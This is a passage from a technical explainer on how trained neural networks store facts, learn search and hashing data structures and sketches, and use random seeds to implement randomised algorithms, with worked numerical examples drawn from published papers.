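where the sum runs over all the other facts t. The first term is the right value. The second is interference, which is small if the keys barely overlap. Keys that are sums of two tokens overlap whenever they share a token, so a purely linear memory has the mixed-name problem again. An MLP can reduce it by transforming the keys first.

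Nichani and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, constructed an MLP whose capacity grows in proportion to its parameter count, apart from powers of a logarithm. Their proof assumes that the keys and values are spread evenly over all directions. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, found a simpler and more efficient construction that uses gated neurons. Neuron r multiplies two weighted sums of the input, (a_r·x)(g_r·x), where the weights a_r and g_r are random. The output weights are again a sum over facts, with these products in place of the raw keys.

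On average, the overlap between two transformed keys is proportional to the square of their original overlap, so an overlap of 0.1 counts as only 0.01. In the worked example, suppose the token vectors are perpendicular and each pair's sum has length 1. The key px then overlaps by 1 with itself, 0 with qy, and 1/2 with both py and qx. The two sides of the mixed-name equation are equal, since 1 + 0 = 1/2 + 1/2. After squaring, the overlaps are 1, 0, 1/4 and 1/4. The two sides are now 1 and 1/2, and the mixed pairs interfere half as much as before.

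The random layer does the work of a hash here, since it breaks the linear structure without depending on the facts. For keys and values that point evenly in all directions, Garcia and colleagues prove that the right value beats every other by at least

1 − C √(F log F / (md))

where F is the number of facts, m the number of neurons, d the dimension of the keys and C a constant. This stays positive as long as F log F is below some constant times md, the size of one weight matrix. The capacity therefore grows as fast as the bit count allows. For the same number of facts, the construction of Nichani and colleagues needs 10 to 104 times as many parameters as the best version, which fits the weights to the facts by least squares. But gradient descent is still ahead. Hazy Research's *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (2026), a summary by the same team, puts the constructed networks within a factor of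 6 to 10 of trained ones. The proof also doesn't cover sums of two tokens, which are not evenly spread.

Garcia and colleagues also prove that, under a mild condition on its neurons, an MLP can be rewritten as an associative memory of its own outputs. This memory includes a correction for overlaps between the neurons' responses, which exactly cancels the interference introduced by adding up the facts. The theorem therefore holds whatever a trained network has learned, so it can't show that training finds the random construction.

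About seven months earlier, in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, the same group (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) had fixed only one of the two random matrices. They chose the gates g_r at random and then calculated the other input weights. Once the gates are fixed, the output is a linear function of these weights, so requiring each key to produce its target gives a system of linear equations. A random projection shortens each target to q numbers, and the output matrix reverses it. F facts give about Fq equations in md unknown weights, so the network can store about md/q facts.

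Gibson pointed Linsefors and Bushnaq to this construction just before they published the challenge. In their preliminary tests, an adapted version stored more facts than both their hand-coded and partly trained networks, but far fewer than fully trained ones. They did not switch to it because it seems very unlike anything gradient descent would or could learn. Gradient descent can solve the linear equations when the gates are frozen, but ordinary training changes the gates and the output matrix at the same time, and nothing in the loss would keep the gates random or make the output matrix reverse a random projection.

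Packing facts as tightly as possible can also make them harder for a language model to use. When Garcia and colleagues put fact-storing MLPs behind an attention layer, which passes on slightly noisy keys, the model couldn't use the facts reliably until the right answers scored clearly higher than the wrong ones. Dugan and colleagues had already found a trade-off between the number of facts an MLP stores and how well a transformer can use them. The challenge has no noise and counts an answer as correct even if it scores only slightly higher than the others.

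### Replies to the challenge

One reader investigated why networks in the transformer experiments with normalisation layers, ReLU neurons, no biases and no connection around the MLP had learned surprisingly few facts. In these networks, normalisation only multiplies all the logits by the same positive number, so it can't change which is highest. The reader took weights that stored 672 facts in a network without normalisation and copied them into one with it. All 672 answers stayed correct, although training the second network directly had never got beyond 504. The measured capacities therefore reflect what training can find, which may be well below what the architecture can hold.

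Another reader reported a formula for the weights of bilinear layers, the kind Garcia and colleagues use, but couldn't transfer it to an ordinary MLP. In that solution the facts depend on one another, so adding one means adjusting the weights for all the others, whereas a hash table would need to change only one slot.

Bushnaq then reported that he and Dan Braun had given the challenge to AI agents. As he recalled, the agents had found hand-coded weights that stored about as many facts as trained ones, and sometimes slightly more. If that holds up, the gaps of 9.7 and 3.5 times are out of date. A reader asked whether those solutions withstand noise as well as trained weights do. Bushnaq was still checking the results before publishing them, and had meanwhile given the agents the harder task of finding weights and neuron patterns that also look like those of a trained network.

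## Networks trained to build their own data structures

A fact-storing network keeps its table in its weights, so adding a fact requires more training. Programmers more often need a procedure that can organise any new dataset and then answer questions about it quickly. In *Discovering Data Structures*, Salemohamed, Charlin and colleagues (2024) trained networks to do both without specifying which data structure to use. Their main task is nearest-neighbour search, which means finding the point closest to a query q among N given points.

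One network receives all N points and orders them for storage. A second network receives the query but not the points, and may look up only M of the stored points, where M is much smaller than N. Gradient descent trains the two together. Salemohamed and colleagues (NeurIPS 2025) report that their trained pairs resemble binary search, k-d trees or locality-sensitive hashing (which tends to give nearby points the same code), depending on the data.

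### Training through a sort and a lookup

The first network is an eight-layer transformer that outputs one score for each point. A separate sorting function then arranges the points by score, so the network can produce any order but can't alter the points.

An ordinary sort would block gradient descent because a small change in a score usually leaves the order, and therefore the loss, unchanged. When two items do swap places, the loss jumps. A differentiable sort avoids this by allowing partial swaps. One common version compares two items with scores a and b, and gives the first item a weight of 1/(1 + e^(−(b−a)/τ)) in the earlier place, where τ controls how sharp the comparison is. The second item gets the remaining weight. With scores of 1.0 and 1.2 and τ = 0.1, the earlier place holds 88 percent of the first item and 12 percent of the second. Any change in either score alters this mixture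 a little, which provides a gradient for training. As the scores move apart, the mixture approaches an ordinary sorted order.

The second network consists of M small MLPs, one for each lookup. Each MLP receives the query and the positions and values from all earlier lookups, and outputs a score for every storage position. During training, a softmax turns these scores into weights m_j, and the lookup returns the blend Σ m_j x_j, where x_j is the point at position j. After training, the lookup returns only the point at the highest-scoring position. The network's answer is the point returned by the last lookup.

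Blending creates a loophole, because one lookup could gather a little information from every point. Salemohamed and colleagues discourage this by adding random noise to the scores before the softmax during training. Suppose a network has one lookup, three sorted points and no information about the query. If the three scores are equal, the lookup returns the average of the points, which is a safe guess under squared error. But if the noise adds 2 to the first score, the weight of the first point jumps from 33 to 79 percent and the guess moves towards it. If the middle score is instead 10 higher than the others, the same noise leaves the middle point with over 99.9 percent of the weight. Definite choices are less sensitive to the noise, so training favours them.

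The only training signal is the correct answer. The loss is either the squared distance between the returned point and the true nearest neighbour, or the cross-entropy for the neighbour's position. The gradient passes back through the lookups to the second network and through the sort to the first. Training ran for up to four million steps of 1,024 examples each, and none of the examples contained a sorted list or a search path.

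### Sorting and searching in one dimension

In the simplest setting, the points are 100 numbers drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and the network can make seven lookups. This is just enough for binary search, which looks at the middle of a sorted list, discards the half that can't contain the answer, and repeats. The search path always includes the numbers immediately below and above the query, and one of these is the nearest neighbour.

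The trained network put about 99.5 percent of the numbers in their correct sorted places. As a control, Salemohamed and colleagues froze the first network at its random starting weights and trained only the second. The frozen network placed about 9 percent correctly, compared with the 1 percent expected from a random order. Its scores therefore probably rose or fell somewhat with the input, but most of the accuracy came from training the first network.

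The search over the sorted numbers outperformed binary search until the final lookup, where it did worse. Salemohamed and colleagues suspect that the misplaced numbers caused the worse final result. The search had an early advantage because it knew the distribution. If the query is 0.8, about 90 of the 100 numbers should lie below it, with a standard deviation of three. A good first lookup is therefore near position 90, while binary search starts at position 50 and needs three lookups to narrow the range to about 12 positions. Salemohamed and colleagues plotted the first lookups and found that they were close to the query's likely position. This approach, called interpolation search, dates from 1957.

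The network also adapted when some numbers were queried more often than others. In another experiment, the data were whole numbers from 1 to 200 and the queries followed a Zipf distribution, in which number i is queried with probability proportional to 1/i^1.2. The ten smallest numbers account for about 64 percent of these queries. When limited to fewer lookups than binary search needs, the trained network did much better than binary search and slightly better than a search tree that other researchers had designed for such data.

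To test whether the network could learn binary search itself, Salemohamed and colleagues had to generate lists in which a query's position couldn't be guessed from its value. They drew the median from a wide range, drew the distances to the quarter points on either side from a range seven times smaller, and continued in this way down a balanced tree. The numbers varied so much in scale that training became difficult with more than 16, so this experiment used 15 numbers and three lookups.

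On these data, the network first looked at the middle number, then at roughly the 25th or 75th percentile, and so on. Its error after each lookup closely matched that of binary search. This match is more informative than the success rate, since binary search can reach only 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 of the 15 positions in three lookups.

The evidence comes from behaviour. Salemohamed and colleagues trained a version for the uniform data in which no lookup had access to earlier results, and it performed worse, so the full network must be using earlier results. They don't report an intervention, though a simple one would be to change the value that the first lookup returns from just below the query to just above it and check whether the second lookup moves to the other half of the list.

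The learned search is also less general than textbook binary search, which is a single rule that works on lists of any length. The network has a different MLP for each lookup, and each MLP has one output for every position in a list of fixed length. With 15 numbers, the network could imitate binary search by learning which seven positions to check and when to check each one.

In one of two further experiments, the pair of networks learned to store and search images of handwritten numbers from 0 to 199. The only training signal was which image in each dataset had the number nearest to the query's. A third network, trained with the other two, learned to turn each image into a single value that followed the order of the numbers. The first network sorted these values with 98 percent accuracy, and the search found the right image almost every time.

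In the other experiment, the first network could store extra numbers that it computed alongside 50 uniformly distributed ones, and the second had only two lookups. With four extra numbers, the networks found the nearest neighbour 52.0 percent of the time, compared with 11.7 percent for a table that divides the range into four buckets and stores the data point nearest the middle of each. Salemohamed and colleagues fitted a linear function to the extra numbers and found that each was roughly a weighted sum of the data values around one part of the sorted list. Such a sum measures how far the dataset has shifted from its expected position, so the second lookup can correct for the shift.

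### Splitting the plane like a k-d tree

Points in a plane have no single sorted order. A k-d tree instead splits the points at their median along the first coordinate, splits each half at its own median along the second, and continues to alternate. A search follows the branch that contains the query, then checks other branches if a closer point could lie across a boundary.

With 100 uniformly distributed points and six lookups, the trained networks found the nearest neighbour 75 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for a k-d tree. As in one dimension, they could use a query's coordinates to estimate where its neighbour should be. The first network stored points next to each other if they were close together in the plane.

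The resemblance to a k-d tree appeared when both coordinates followed the hard distribution. To test it, Salemohamed and colleagues mapped the average distance between the points stored at each pair of positions, both along each coordinate and in the plane. They made the same maps for a k-d tree with its points listed from left to right. If the tree splits on the first coordinate first, the map for that coordinate shows two blocks, one for the low half and one for the high half. The map for the second coordinate looks like a checkerboard, because the first and third quarters of the list both hold low values of that coordinate.

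The maps for the trained network showed approximately this pattern with the coordinates exchanged, because the network had split on the second coordinate first. The order makes no difference, since the two coordinates have the same distribution. The maps show how the network stores points but not how it searches them. The evidence about the search is weaker, because the network's error roughly tracked that of a k-d tree, but other ways of searching the same layout could produce similar error.

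### Learned hashing in thirty dimensions

Trees become inefficient in many dimensions because a search may have to backtrack through very many branches. Hashing is a common alternative. Salemohamed and colleagues tested 100 random points on a sphere in 30 dimensions, with six lookups. Each query had an inner product of 0.8 with one of the points, so the two were about 37 degrees apart.

The baseline for comparison was the classical hash, which takes the signs of a random projection onto K vectors. It divides the points into 2^K buckets, and a search examines the bucket that matches the query's signs. Four vectors give 16 buckets of about six points each, so six lookups are enough to search an average bucket. The query and its neighbour are about 37 degrees apart, so they get the same sign from a random vector about 80 percent of the time and share all four signs about 40 percent of the time.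 Some buckets hold more than six points, which lowers the success rate further.

The trained networks found the nearest neighbour 35.0 percent of the time, compared with 30.0 percent for the classical hash at its best K. Six random lookups would succeed 6 percent of the time. Another baseline, k-means, which learns its buckets by grouping points around cluster centres, reached 35.3 percent. With 10,000 test queries, the sampling error is about half a percentage point, so the networks and k-means did equally well.

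To see what the networks had learned, Salemohamed and colleagues studied a much smaller case, with eight points and one lookup. They fitted eight linear classifiers to predict which position the second network would look up for a given query. The classifiers' coefficient vectors, each with 30 entries, all lay in the same two-dimensional plane, so the lookup depended only on the query's projection onto that plane. The first network had placed the data points by their projection onto the same plane. Points from a given region of the plane mostly went to the position where the second network would look for them, but not always, because several points in a dataset can fall in one region and each position holds only one.

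Both networks must use the same code, as a hash table must use the same function to store an item and to find it again. They learned a shared code in training, although neither had direct access to the other's weights. Queries went to eight positions, but the signs of two projections can distinguish only four regions, so the learned code is not exactly the classical hash. The sphere has no preferred direction, so the choice of plane probably depends on the starting weights, like the orientation of a pentagon in the toy models of superposition.

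Salemohamed and colleagues show the projection only for the small case. The 35.0 percent result comes from networks with 100 points and six lookups, which could work differently. Some indirect evidence suggests that these networks also use a hash. When lookups could not use earlier results, accuracy rose slightly in 30 dimensions but fell in one dimension. This would be expected if the one-dimensional networks search step by step and the 30-dimensional ones hash, because a hash picks its bucket without looking at stored points.

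### Counting items in a stream

Salemohamed and colleagues also tried a task in which items arrive one at a time and the network has to estimate how often each has appeared, using less memory than one counter per item would take. The standard solution is the count-min sketch, which resembles a Bloom filter with counters in place of bits.

The sketch has d rows of w counters, and each row has its own hash function. When an item arrives, the sketch adds 1 to the item's counter in every row. To estimate the item's count, it reads the same d counters and takes the smallest. Collisions can only make a counter too high, so the estimate is never below the true count, just as a Bloom filter never misses a member.

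In a stream of T items, collisions add at most T/w to a given counter on average. This excess can't be negative, so the probability that it reaches 2T/w is at most 1/2. The estimate is too high by 2T/w or more only if all d counters are, which has probability at most (1/2)^d.

The trained version had 32 memory positions and one, two or four lookups. For each arriving item, an MLP selected the positions to change and the amount to add to each. At query time, other MLPs selected the positions to read and turned their values into an estimate. Each stream contained 100 items drawn from 1,000 numbers with a Zipf distribution. Salemohamed and colleagues shuffled the frequency ranking for every stream, so the networks could learn that a few items would be common, but not which ones.

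The networks had a lower average error than the count-min sketch for all three numbers of lookups, and their error fell with more lookups. The sketch's error rose because it divided the 32 counters among more rows. Collisions add an average of about three to a rare item's counter with one row, but about 12 with four rows of eight counters, and taking the smallest of the four counters doesn't fully compensate.

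The learned method was similar to a count-min sketch, but for each arrival it added 0.87 with one lookup and 0.93 with two, instead of 1. Suppose a counter holds one occurrence of a rare item and five of other items. The ordinary sketch estimates 6, an error of 5, while an increment of 0.87 gives 5.22, an error of 4.22. But an item with 20 occurrences and no collisions gets an estimate of 17.4. The learned structure therefore has a lower average error than the ordinary sketch, without the guarantee that estimates are never too low.

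To test this explanation, Salemohamed and colleagues put the learned increments into an ordinary count-min sketch. With one or two lookups, it matched the trained networks' performance. A hash plus a smaller increment is therefore enough to explain the error at these settings. On a much larger dataset of internet traffic, with about 30 million packets in a minute, adjusting the increment also cut the sketch's error by up to half at some memory sizes.

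The networks gained much more when they could recognise common items in advance. In an experiment with images of handwritten numbers, the numbers had the same frequency ranking in every stream. The network learned to reserve separate positions for the most frequent numbers, which a hash designed to scatter all items alike can't do. Its average error was 0.15, compared with 2.81 for a count-min sketch that received the numbers themselves instead of images.

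Training failed, however, when the distribution was very skewed and the ranking changed from stream to stream. Salemohamed and colleagues explain this with an example that has two items, A and B, and two counters, so a perfect solution exists. In the example, both items start with a stronger connection to the first counter than to the second. A is far more common in half the streams, and B is far more common in the other half. In each stream, gradient descent strengthens the more common item's connection to the first counter, so both items end up sharing that counter while the second stays nearly empty. If B had started with a stronger connection to the second counter, the same process would have separated them.

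This explanation is still a hypothesis, because the two-item case leaves out the neural networks. But it suggests an advantage of a supplied hash function, which spreads items over the counters without training.

### Learned addresses and supplied hashes

Networks trained as membership filters can be compared more closely with the Bloom filter. In *Meta-Learning Neural Bloom Filters*, Rae, Bartunov and Lillicrap (2019) gave a network a memory with several slots and a fixed procedure for using it.

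1. An encoder network turns an item x into a query vector q and a short list of numbers w to write.
2. A softmax over the inner products of q with a set of learned slot vectors gives an address a, which assigns a weight a_j to each slot j.
3. To insert the item, add a_j w to every slot.
4. To test for membership, compute the address in the same way, multiply each slot by its weight, and pass the results to an MLP that outputs a score.

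The softmax address replaces a Bloom filter's hash functions, and addition replaces switching bits on. Training uses a new set of items at each step, so the network learns how to store sets in general. Once trained, it can store another set in one pass without changing its weights. Unlike a Bloom filter, the network sometimes misses items that are in the set, so Rae and colleagues put those items in an ordinary Bloom filter and included its size in their measurements.

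The savings depended on how predictable the sets were. When each set contained 500 images of the same digit, the memory took 382 bits, about a twelfth of what a Bloom filter would need for a 1 percent false-positive rate. For sets of 5,000 alphabetically consecutive strings, it took 1.5 kilobits, compared with 47.9 for a Bloom filter. But anyone with the full list of 2.5 million strings could specify such a set in about 21 bits by giving its starting point. The network probably saved space by learning something about the order of the strings rather than by hashing them more efficiently. Rae and colleagues conclude that the classical filter works best when the data have no such structure.

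Their most useful experiment for interpreting these networks changed the memory procedure but kept the task the same. Each network had ten slots and had to decide whether an image belonged to the same digit class as a stored set.

The full network spread most classes over several slots and wrote a distinctive pair of numbers for each class. Rae and colleagues compare this to a Bloom-g filter, a variant that stores identifying tokens instead of single bits. When they fixed w so that the network could write only 1s, some classes still used several slots each, with overlaps between classes, as in an ordinary Bloom filter. When they also replaced the read step with a weighted sum, Σ a_j M_j, where M_j is the content of slot j, each class got its own slot. They compare this solution to perfect hashing, which avoids collisions.

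The weighted sum leads to separate slots. If a stored set belongs to a class with address a, the memory is proportional to a, and reading it with another class's address b gives a result proportional to a·b. Other classes are best kept from registering by making this inner product zero. Softmax weights are never negative, so the product can be close to zero only if the two addresses use different slots. With ten classes and ten slots, that leaves one slot per class. The full read step instead passes each weighted slot to an MLP separately, so the network can check a whole pattern and addresses can overlap.

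Gradient descent also had trouble spreading items over a larger memory. When Rae and colleagues restricted each address to a few slots, the network kept using the same ones and left most of the memory unused. They fixed this by adding a step that rescales the query vectors so that their components are uncorrelated and have equal variance. If the slot vectors are also random, this makes the choice of slots close to uniform, which is what a Bloom filter requires of its hash functions.

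The meta-sketch, a system for frequency estimation, learned where to store items but had to be retrained for new kinds of data. *Lego Sketch* (Feng, Cao and colleagues, 2025) replaced its learned addresses with ordinary hash functions. These give each item five positions in memory, and other hash functions select five increments for it from a learned list. Training also produces two networks, one that estimates the stream's overall properties from the memory and another that turns the item's five stored values into a count.

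This design still uses a count-min rule. Dividing each stored value by the item's increment gives five estimates of its count, and the smallest serves as a fallback when the stream has few distinct items or an unfamiliar degree of skew. In tests on messages from a Linux mailing list, the average relative error was 21 percent of the count-min sketch's with 0.6 megabytes of memory and 46 percent with 3.6 megabytes. With the larger memory, it was also 21 percent of the meta-sketch's. Feng and colleagues changed several parts at once, so these results don't isolate the effect of the addresses, but they show that a neural sketch can do well without learning addresses. When they fixed the list of increments instead of training it, the error rose markedly at larger memory sizes, so learning the increments did help.

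### How much the scaffold supplies

A network can resemble an algorithm partly because its designers built in some of the algorithm's steps. An older experiment on the fast Fourier transform is an extreme example. The discrete Fourier transform breaks N numbers x_0, …, x_(N−1) into frequencies

X_k = Σ x_n e^(−2πikn/N)

Calculating these sums directly takes N² multiplications. The fast algorithm separates the even-numbered inputs from the odd-numbered ones and transforms each half. If E_k and O_k are the results for the two halves, then

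X_k = E_k + e^(−2πik/N) O_k and X_(k+N/2) = E_k − e^(−2πik/N) O_k

Repeating the split gives log₂ N levels of combining, and each level is a matrix with only two non-zero entries per row. For N = 1,024, this takes at most about 20,000 multiplications instead of more than a million.

In *Learning Fast Algorithms for Linear Transforms Using Butterfly Factorizations*, Dao, Gu and colleagues (2019) fixed the positions of the non-zero entries in these matrices and trained their values. They also trained the reordering of the inputs. At each level, the program could use or skip each of three steps: separating inputs in even positions from those in odd positions, reversing the first half, and reversing the second half. This gives eight possibilities per level, and more than a billion combinations across the ten levels for N = 1,024. As with the differentiable sort, the program used weighted mixtures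 of the possibilities during training, and it typically ended with at least 99 percent of the weight on one.

The trained matrices reproduced the Fourier transform to machine precision for sizes up to 1,024. Their speed came from the design, because any set of matrices with this pattern of non-zero entries is fast to apply. Gradient descent found the coefficients and the ordering that turn the pattern into a Fourier transform. Dao and colleagues also mention earlier work on learning Strassen's method, which multiplies 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of the usual eight.

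The nearest-neighbour networks had more freedom, but their designers still supplied the separation between storing and searching, the limit on lookups, and the sort. In one dimension, the sort made the first network's task much easier. The network only had to output a score that rose or fell steadily with the input, and copying the input would have been enough. But because the loss measured only the final answer, the network still had to learn that a sorted order was useful.

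When Salemohamed and colleagues removed the sort and had the transformer output the stored points directly, it failed to preserve them exactly. They also found training was slower, because the network had to learn to reproduce the data as well as reorder it. They argue that the sort doesn't limit what the network can learn, because any arrangement of the points is a permutation. That is true, but some arrangements may still be harder to learn than others when the sort is used.

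The k-d tree is better evidence that training found a data structure, because scoring each point on its own can't produce one. A point's place depends on which side of the median it falls, and the median changes from one dataset to the next, so the transformer has to compare each point with the others before it assigns a score. Neither the sort nor the lookup limit requires the transformer to alternate between coordinates.

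Salemohamed and colleagues also trained a version of the search network that runs one shared MLP seven times in a loop, using uniform one-dimensional data. This version is a useful comparison because it uses the same weights for every lookup, so it can't learn a separate table for each step. Training it on the hard distribution would better test whether gradient descent can find the repeated rule that defines binary search.

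## Transformers that learn to use a random seed

The networks described so far are deterministic once trained, whereas a randomised algorithm can give a different answer each time it runs. The Rabin-Miller test for prime numbers shows why this can help. The test picks a number called a base and checks a condition that every prime meets, but that a composite number meets for at most a quarter of the possible bases. A program that always used base 2 would wrongly accept 2,047 (23 × 89) as a prime every time. Testing ten randomly chosen bases instead reduces the chance of accepting any given composite number to less than one in a million.

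Von Oswald, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Randomized Algorithms with Transformers*, tested whether training can produce randomised algorithms. They gave small transformers a new random seed on every run, along with the input. A network can ignore the seed by setting the weights that read it to zero. In their experiments, ordinary training produced networks that ignored the seed, but a loss that emphasises the hardest inputs produced networks that used it.

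### Why ordinary training ignores the seed

Let L(x, r) be the network's loss on input x with seed r. Ordinary training lowers the average of L over random inputs X and random seeds R. This average satisfies

min_r E[L(X, r)] ≤ E[L(X, R)] ≤ max_x E[L(x, R)]

The left inequality holds because each seed has its own average loss over the inputs and the middle term is the average of those averages, so at least one seed must do at least as well as the middle term. Fixing that seed gives a deterministic network with no higher loss, although there is no efficient general way to find the seed. The right inequality holds because some input must be at least as hard as the average input. Together they lead to Yao's minimax principle, which Andrew Yao published in 1977. For any distribution of inputs, the average loss of the best deterministic algorithm is a lower limit on the worst-case loss of every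 randomised one.

Ordinary training can even penalise randomness. Suppose a network has no information about a bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If it always gives 1 a probability of 0.5, its cross-entropy loss is 0.69. If the probability is instead 0.9 for half the seeds and 0.1 for the rest, the average loss rises to 1.20.

### A loss that rewards randomness

Suppose there are two inputs, A and B, and a network too small to get both right. With one seed it has a loss of 0 on A and 1 on B, and with another seed the losses are reversed. Either seed alone gives an average loss of 1/2 and a worst-case loss of 1. Choosing between the seeds with equal probability gives the same average, but the expected loss on each input is now 1/2, so the worst-case expected loss is also 1/2.

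This argument assumes an oblivious adversary, who knows the algorithm and the distribution of seeds but must choose the input without knowing the seed. In rock-paper-scissors, such an adversary always beats a player who always chooses rock, but has no advantage over a player who chooses at random.

Von Oswald and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose a network with fixed weights achieves, with each of several seeds, the lowest worst-case loss possible for a deterministic network of its design. If no single input is the worst for all those seeds, picking one of the seeds at random gives a strictly lower worst-case loss than any deterministic network of that design. Random seeds don't improve the worst-case loss if the network is large enough to get every input right without them.

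Training on the worst case requires finding the worst inputs. Earlier researchers trained a second network to do this. *Learning Robust Algorithms for Online Allocation Problems Using Adversarial Training*, a 2020 paper, named its method YaoLearner after Yao's result, and *Adversarial Deep Learning for Online Resource Allocation* (2021) set an algorithm network against an adversary network in a zero-sum game. Von Oswald and colleagues avoid a second network on most of their tasks by using a q-norm loss. For n inputs and m seeds it is

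L_q = [ (1/n) Σ_i ( (1/m) Σ_j L(x_i, r_j) )^q ]^(1/q)

The inner sum gives the average loss on input i over the seeds. Raising this average to the power q makes hard inputs count for more. With q = 1 the objective is the ordinary loss, and as q grows it approaches the largest of the n averages. The gradient weights an input with average loss ℓ in proportion to ℓ^(q−1). An input whose loss is 10 percent higher than another's gets about 2.4 times the weight at q = 10 and about 12,500 times at q = 100.

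The loss rewards randomness only because it averages over seeds before applying the power. With one seed per input, the loss would be the root of an ordinary average of L^q, and Yao's argument would apply again. In the example with inputs A and B and q = 2, the average inside the outer brackets is 0.5 for a deterministic network. For a randomised network it is 0.375 with two seeds and 0.275 with ten, and it approaches 0.25 as the number of seeds grows. More seeds strengthen the reward for randomness, but training with m seeds takes roughly m times as much memory and time as training with one.

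### Remembering more than fits in memory

In the recall task, the transformer reads N key-value pairs, then receives one of the keys and must output its value, which is five random bits. The attention layers omit the softmax, so they work like the associative memories that store facts as sums of key-value products. The matrix that holds these products has a fixed size, so a long enough sequence doesn't fit.

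Suppose the memory can hold only M of the N values. A network that always stores the first M fails whenever the adversary queries a later one. If the network instead uses the seed to choose M values at random, each value is in memory with probability M/N, whichever one the adversary queries.

The following numbers are illustrative and don't describe the trained network. Let M = 10 and N = 20, and suppose the network guesses the bits of unstored values independently for each seed. Each bit is then right with probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.75. A majority vote over runs with 25 seeds gets a bit wrong only if at least 13 runs get it wrong, which happens about 0.3 percent of the time. The vote gets all five bits right at least 98 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for a single run.

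Voting works here because the wrong guesses vary between runs. If the network always output 0 for an unstored bit, a bit whose true value is 1 would be right only in the half of the runs that had stored it, and a vote would do no better than a coin toss. The general condition depends on Δ, the probability of the most common correct answer minus the probability of the most common wrong one. If Δ is positive and there are W possible wrong answers, the vote fails with probability below δ when the number of seeds is more than

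(2/Δ²) ln(W/δ)

The paper prints the fraction inside the logarithm upside down. In the illustration, a vote on whole five-bit values has Δ = 0.5 and W = 31, so 65 seeds are enough to bring the failure rate below 1 percent.

Voting also uses more memory than a single run. Each of the 25 runs reads the whole sequence and fills its own memory, so together they have room for 250 values. A deterministic program with two memories of ten could store all 20 values and never fail. Von Oswald and colleagues say that the voting network has the same capacity as its deterministic counterpart, which is true of the weights but not of the total memory used. The seed makes repeated runs useful, because a deterministic network would make the same mistakes every time.

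The four trained versions of the network combined either the ordinary loss or the q-norm loss with either one fixed seed or fresh seeds. With the ordinary loss, the fixed-seed and fresh-seed networks performed about equally well. On a given input, the fresh-seed network was either right for essentially every seed or wrong for essentially every seed.

With q = 100 and 30 seeds per input, success varied with the seed. On hard inputs, the fresh-seed network did much better than the fixed-seed network trained with the same loss, and was almost perfect with majority voting. "Hard" means the 95th percentile of difficulty, so up to 5 percent of inputs could be harder. For longer sequences, up to 20 pairs, the deterministic network's success rate on hard inputs fell to zero. Twenty values of five bits can form 2^100 different sequences, so the tests can have covered only a sample.

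Variation between seeds appeared rather suddenly at about q = 16. By q = 32, the network had some chance of success on every input tested. At q = 100, using even a few seeds instead of one was enough to beat the deterministic version. In the example with inputs A and B, any q above 1 favours randomness, so the threshold near q = 16 needs another explanation. Using the seed may take up capacity that the network could otherwise use to store values, or gradient descent may not easily find a randomised solution when the reward for it is small.

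### Colouring a cycle

The second task is to colour a cycle of ten vertices, numbered 1 to 10 in random order, using three colours so that neighbours differ. Each token represents one vertex and includes a random number between 0 and 1. An attention mask lets each vertex read only its two neighbours, so in the two-layer network information travels at most two steps along the cycle. Von Oswald and colleagues chose these sizes so that too little information would reach each vertex for a deterministic network to colour every cycle correctly.

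The network has to combine the random numbers with the information available to each vertex about its neighbours. If every vertex picked a colour independently at random, only 1,026 of the 59,049 possible outcomes, or 1.7 percent, would be valid.

Training lowers the expected number of neighbouring pairs with the same colour. With q = 1, the network again ignored the seed and either always or never coloured a given cycle correctly. The randomised network had a clear advantage when q was above 3, and majority voting brought its success rate close to 100 percent. The main setting was q = 10 with ten seeds. The test covered all 181,440 possible cycles, counting a cycle and its reverse as one.

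Voting probably works because the network concentrates its correct answers on a few of each cycle's 1,026 valid colourings. If it spread them over many, the most common wrong colouring could get more votes than any correct one. Voting is also unnecessary for this task, since a program can easily check a colouring and run the network again if it is wrong. With a 60 percent chance of success per run, five runs would all fail only about 1 percent of the time.

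A network can also be random at its output, as language models are when they draw the next token from a probability distribution. Von Oswald and colleagues tried drawing colours from the output probabilities of the fixed-seed network trained with the q-norm loss, but this didn't work as well as the network with random inputs. This is probably because the colours are drawn independently, after the vertices have finished exchanging information. Random numbers supplied at the input pass through the attention layers, so each vertex's colour can depend on its neighbours' numbers.

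### Searching for treasure

The third task puts an agent in the corner of a 5 × 5 grid with a treasure in an unknown cell. The agent has 25 steps to find it, then returns to the start and has another 25 steps to use what it learned. It gains 1 point for finding the treasure and loses 0.1 points for every other step. The only random input is the first token, and the agent always takes the action with the highest score.

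Von Oswald and colleagues tried every treasure position, averaging over ten seeds, and trained on the worst one instead of using the q-norm. They also replaced gradient descent with an evolutionary method that compares populations of 300 weight settings.

Yao's principle limits how much the agent can gain from randomness. A deterministic agent can snake through the grid and reach the other 24 cells in 24 steps. If the treasure is equally likely to be in any of them, no route finds it in fewer than 12.5 steps on average. So every randomised agent takes at least 12.5 steps on average to reach some cell, compared with 24 steps for the last cell on the deterministic route.

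The agent trained on the average reward followed the same route for every seed, while the agent trained on the worst case varied its route with the seed and first reached each cell after roughly the same time on average. On its second attempt, the worst-case agent went straight to the treasure. It earned much more reward than the other agent for the worst positions and nearly as much on average. It needed about ten seeds per position during training to get close to the best average reward.

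The experiment lacks a comparison with a fixed-seed agent trained on the worst case, because that agent didn't learn properly with any of the settings tried. This makes it harder than in the other two tasks to separate the benefit of the random seed from the benefit of worst-case training.

### What the networks do with the seed

These experiments show that the outputs depend on the seed and that this dependence helps on hard inputs. Von Oswald and colleagues don't analyse the weights or activations, so they haven't shown which algorithm any of the networks runs. They describe a classical method for colouring, but the trained network may do something quite different. In the classical method, each vertex selects itself with probability 1/2 and withdraws if a neighbour with priority has also selected itself. The remaining selected vertices take one colour, and the vertices between them then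 determine their own colours.

Even in the recall task, success rates don't show how the seed affects storage. Suppose the network used only one of its ten random bits, storing the first ten values when the bit is 0 and the last ten when it is 1. Each value would be in memory half the time, just as it would if the network used the seed to choose ten of the 20 values at random.

Asking for two values with the same seed would distinguish these methods. With a random selection, both are in memory with probability (10/20) × (9/19), or about 24 percent. With the one-bit switch, the probability is 50 percent for two values in the same half and zero for two in different halves. A researcher could also inspect the network's internals. In a simple design, the first block's MLP erases some values according to a hash of the key and the seed, and the second block's attention stores the rest. If the trained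 network works this way, its memory matrix should contain different values for different seeds, and swapping only the seed bits that this MLP reads should change which values the matrix contains.

### Attacks on fixed codes

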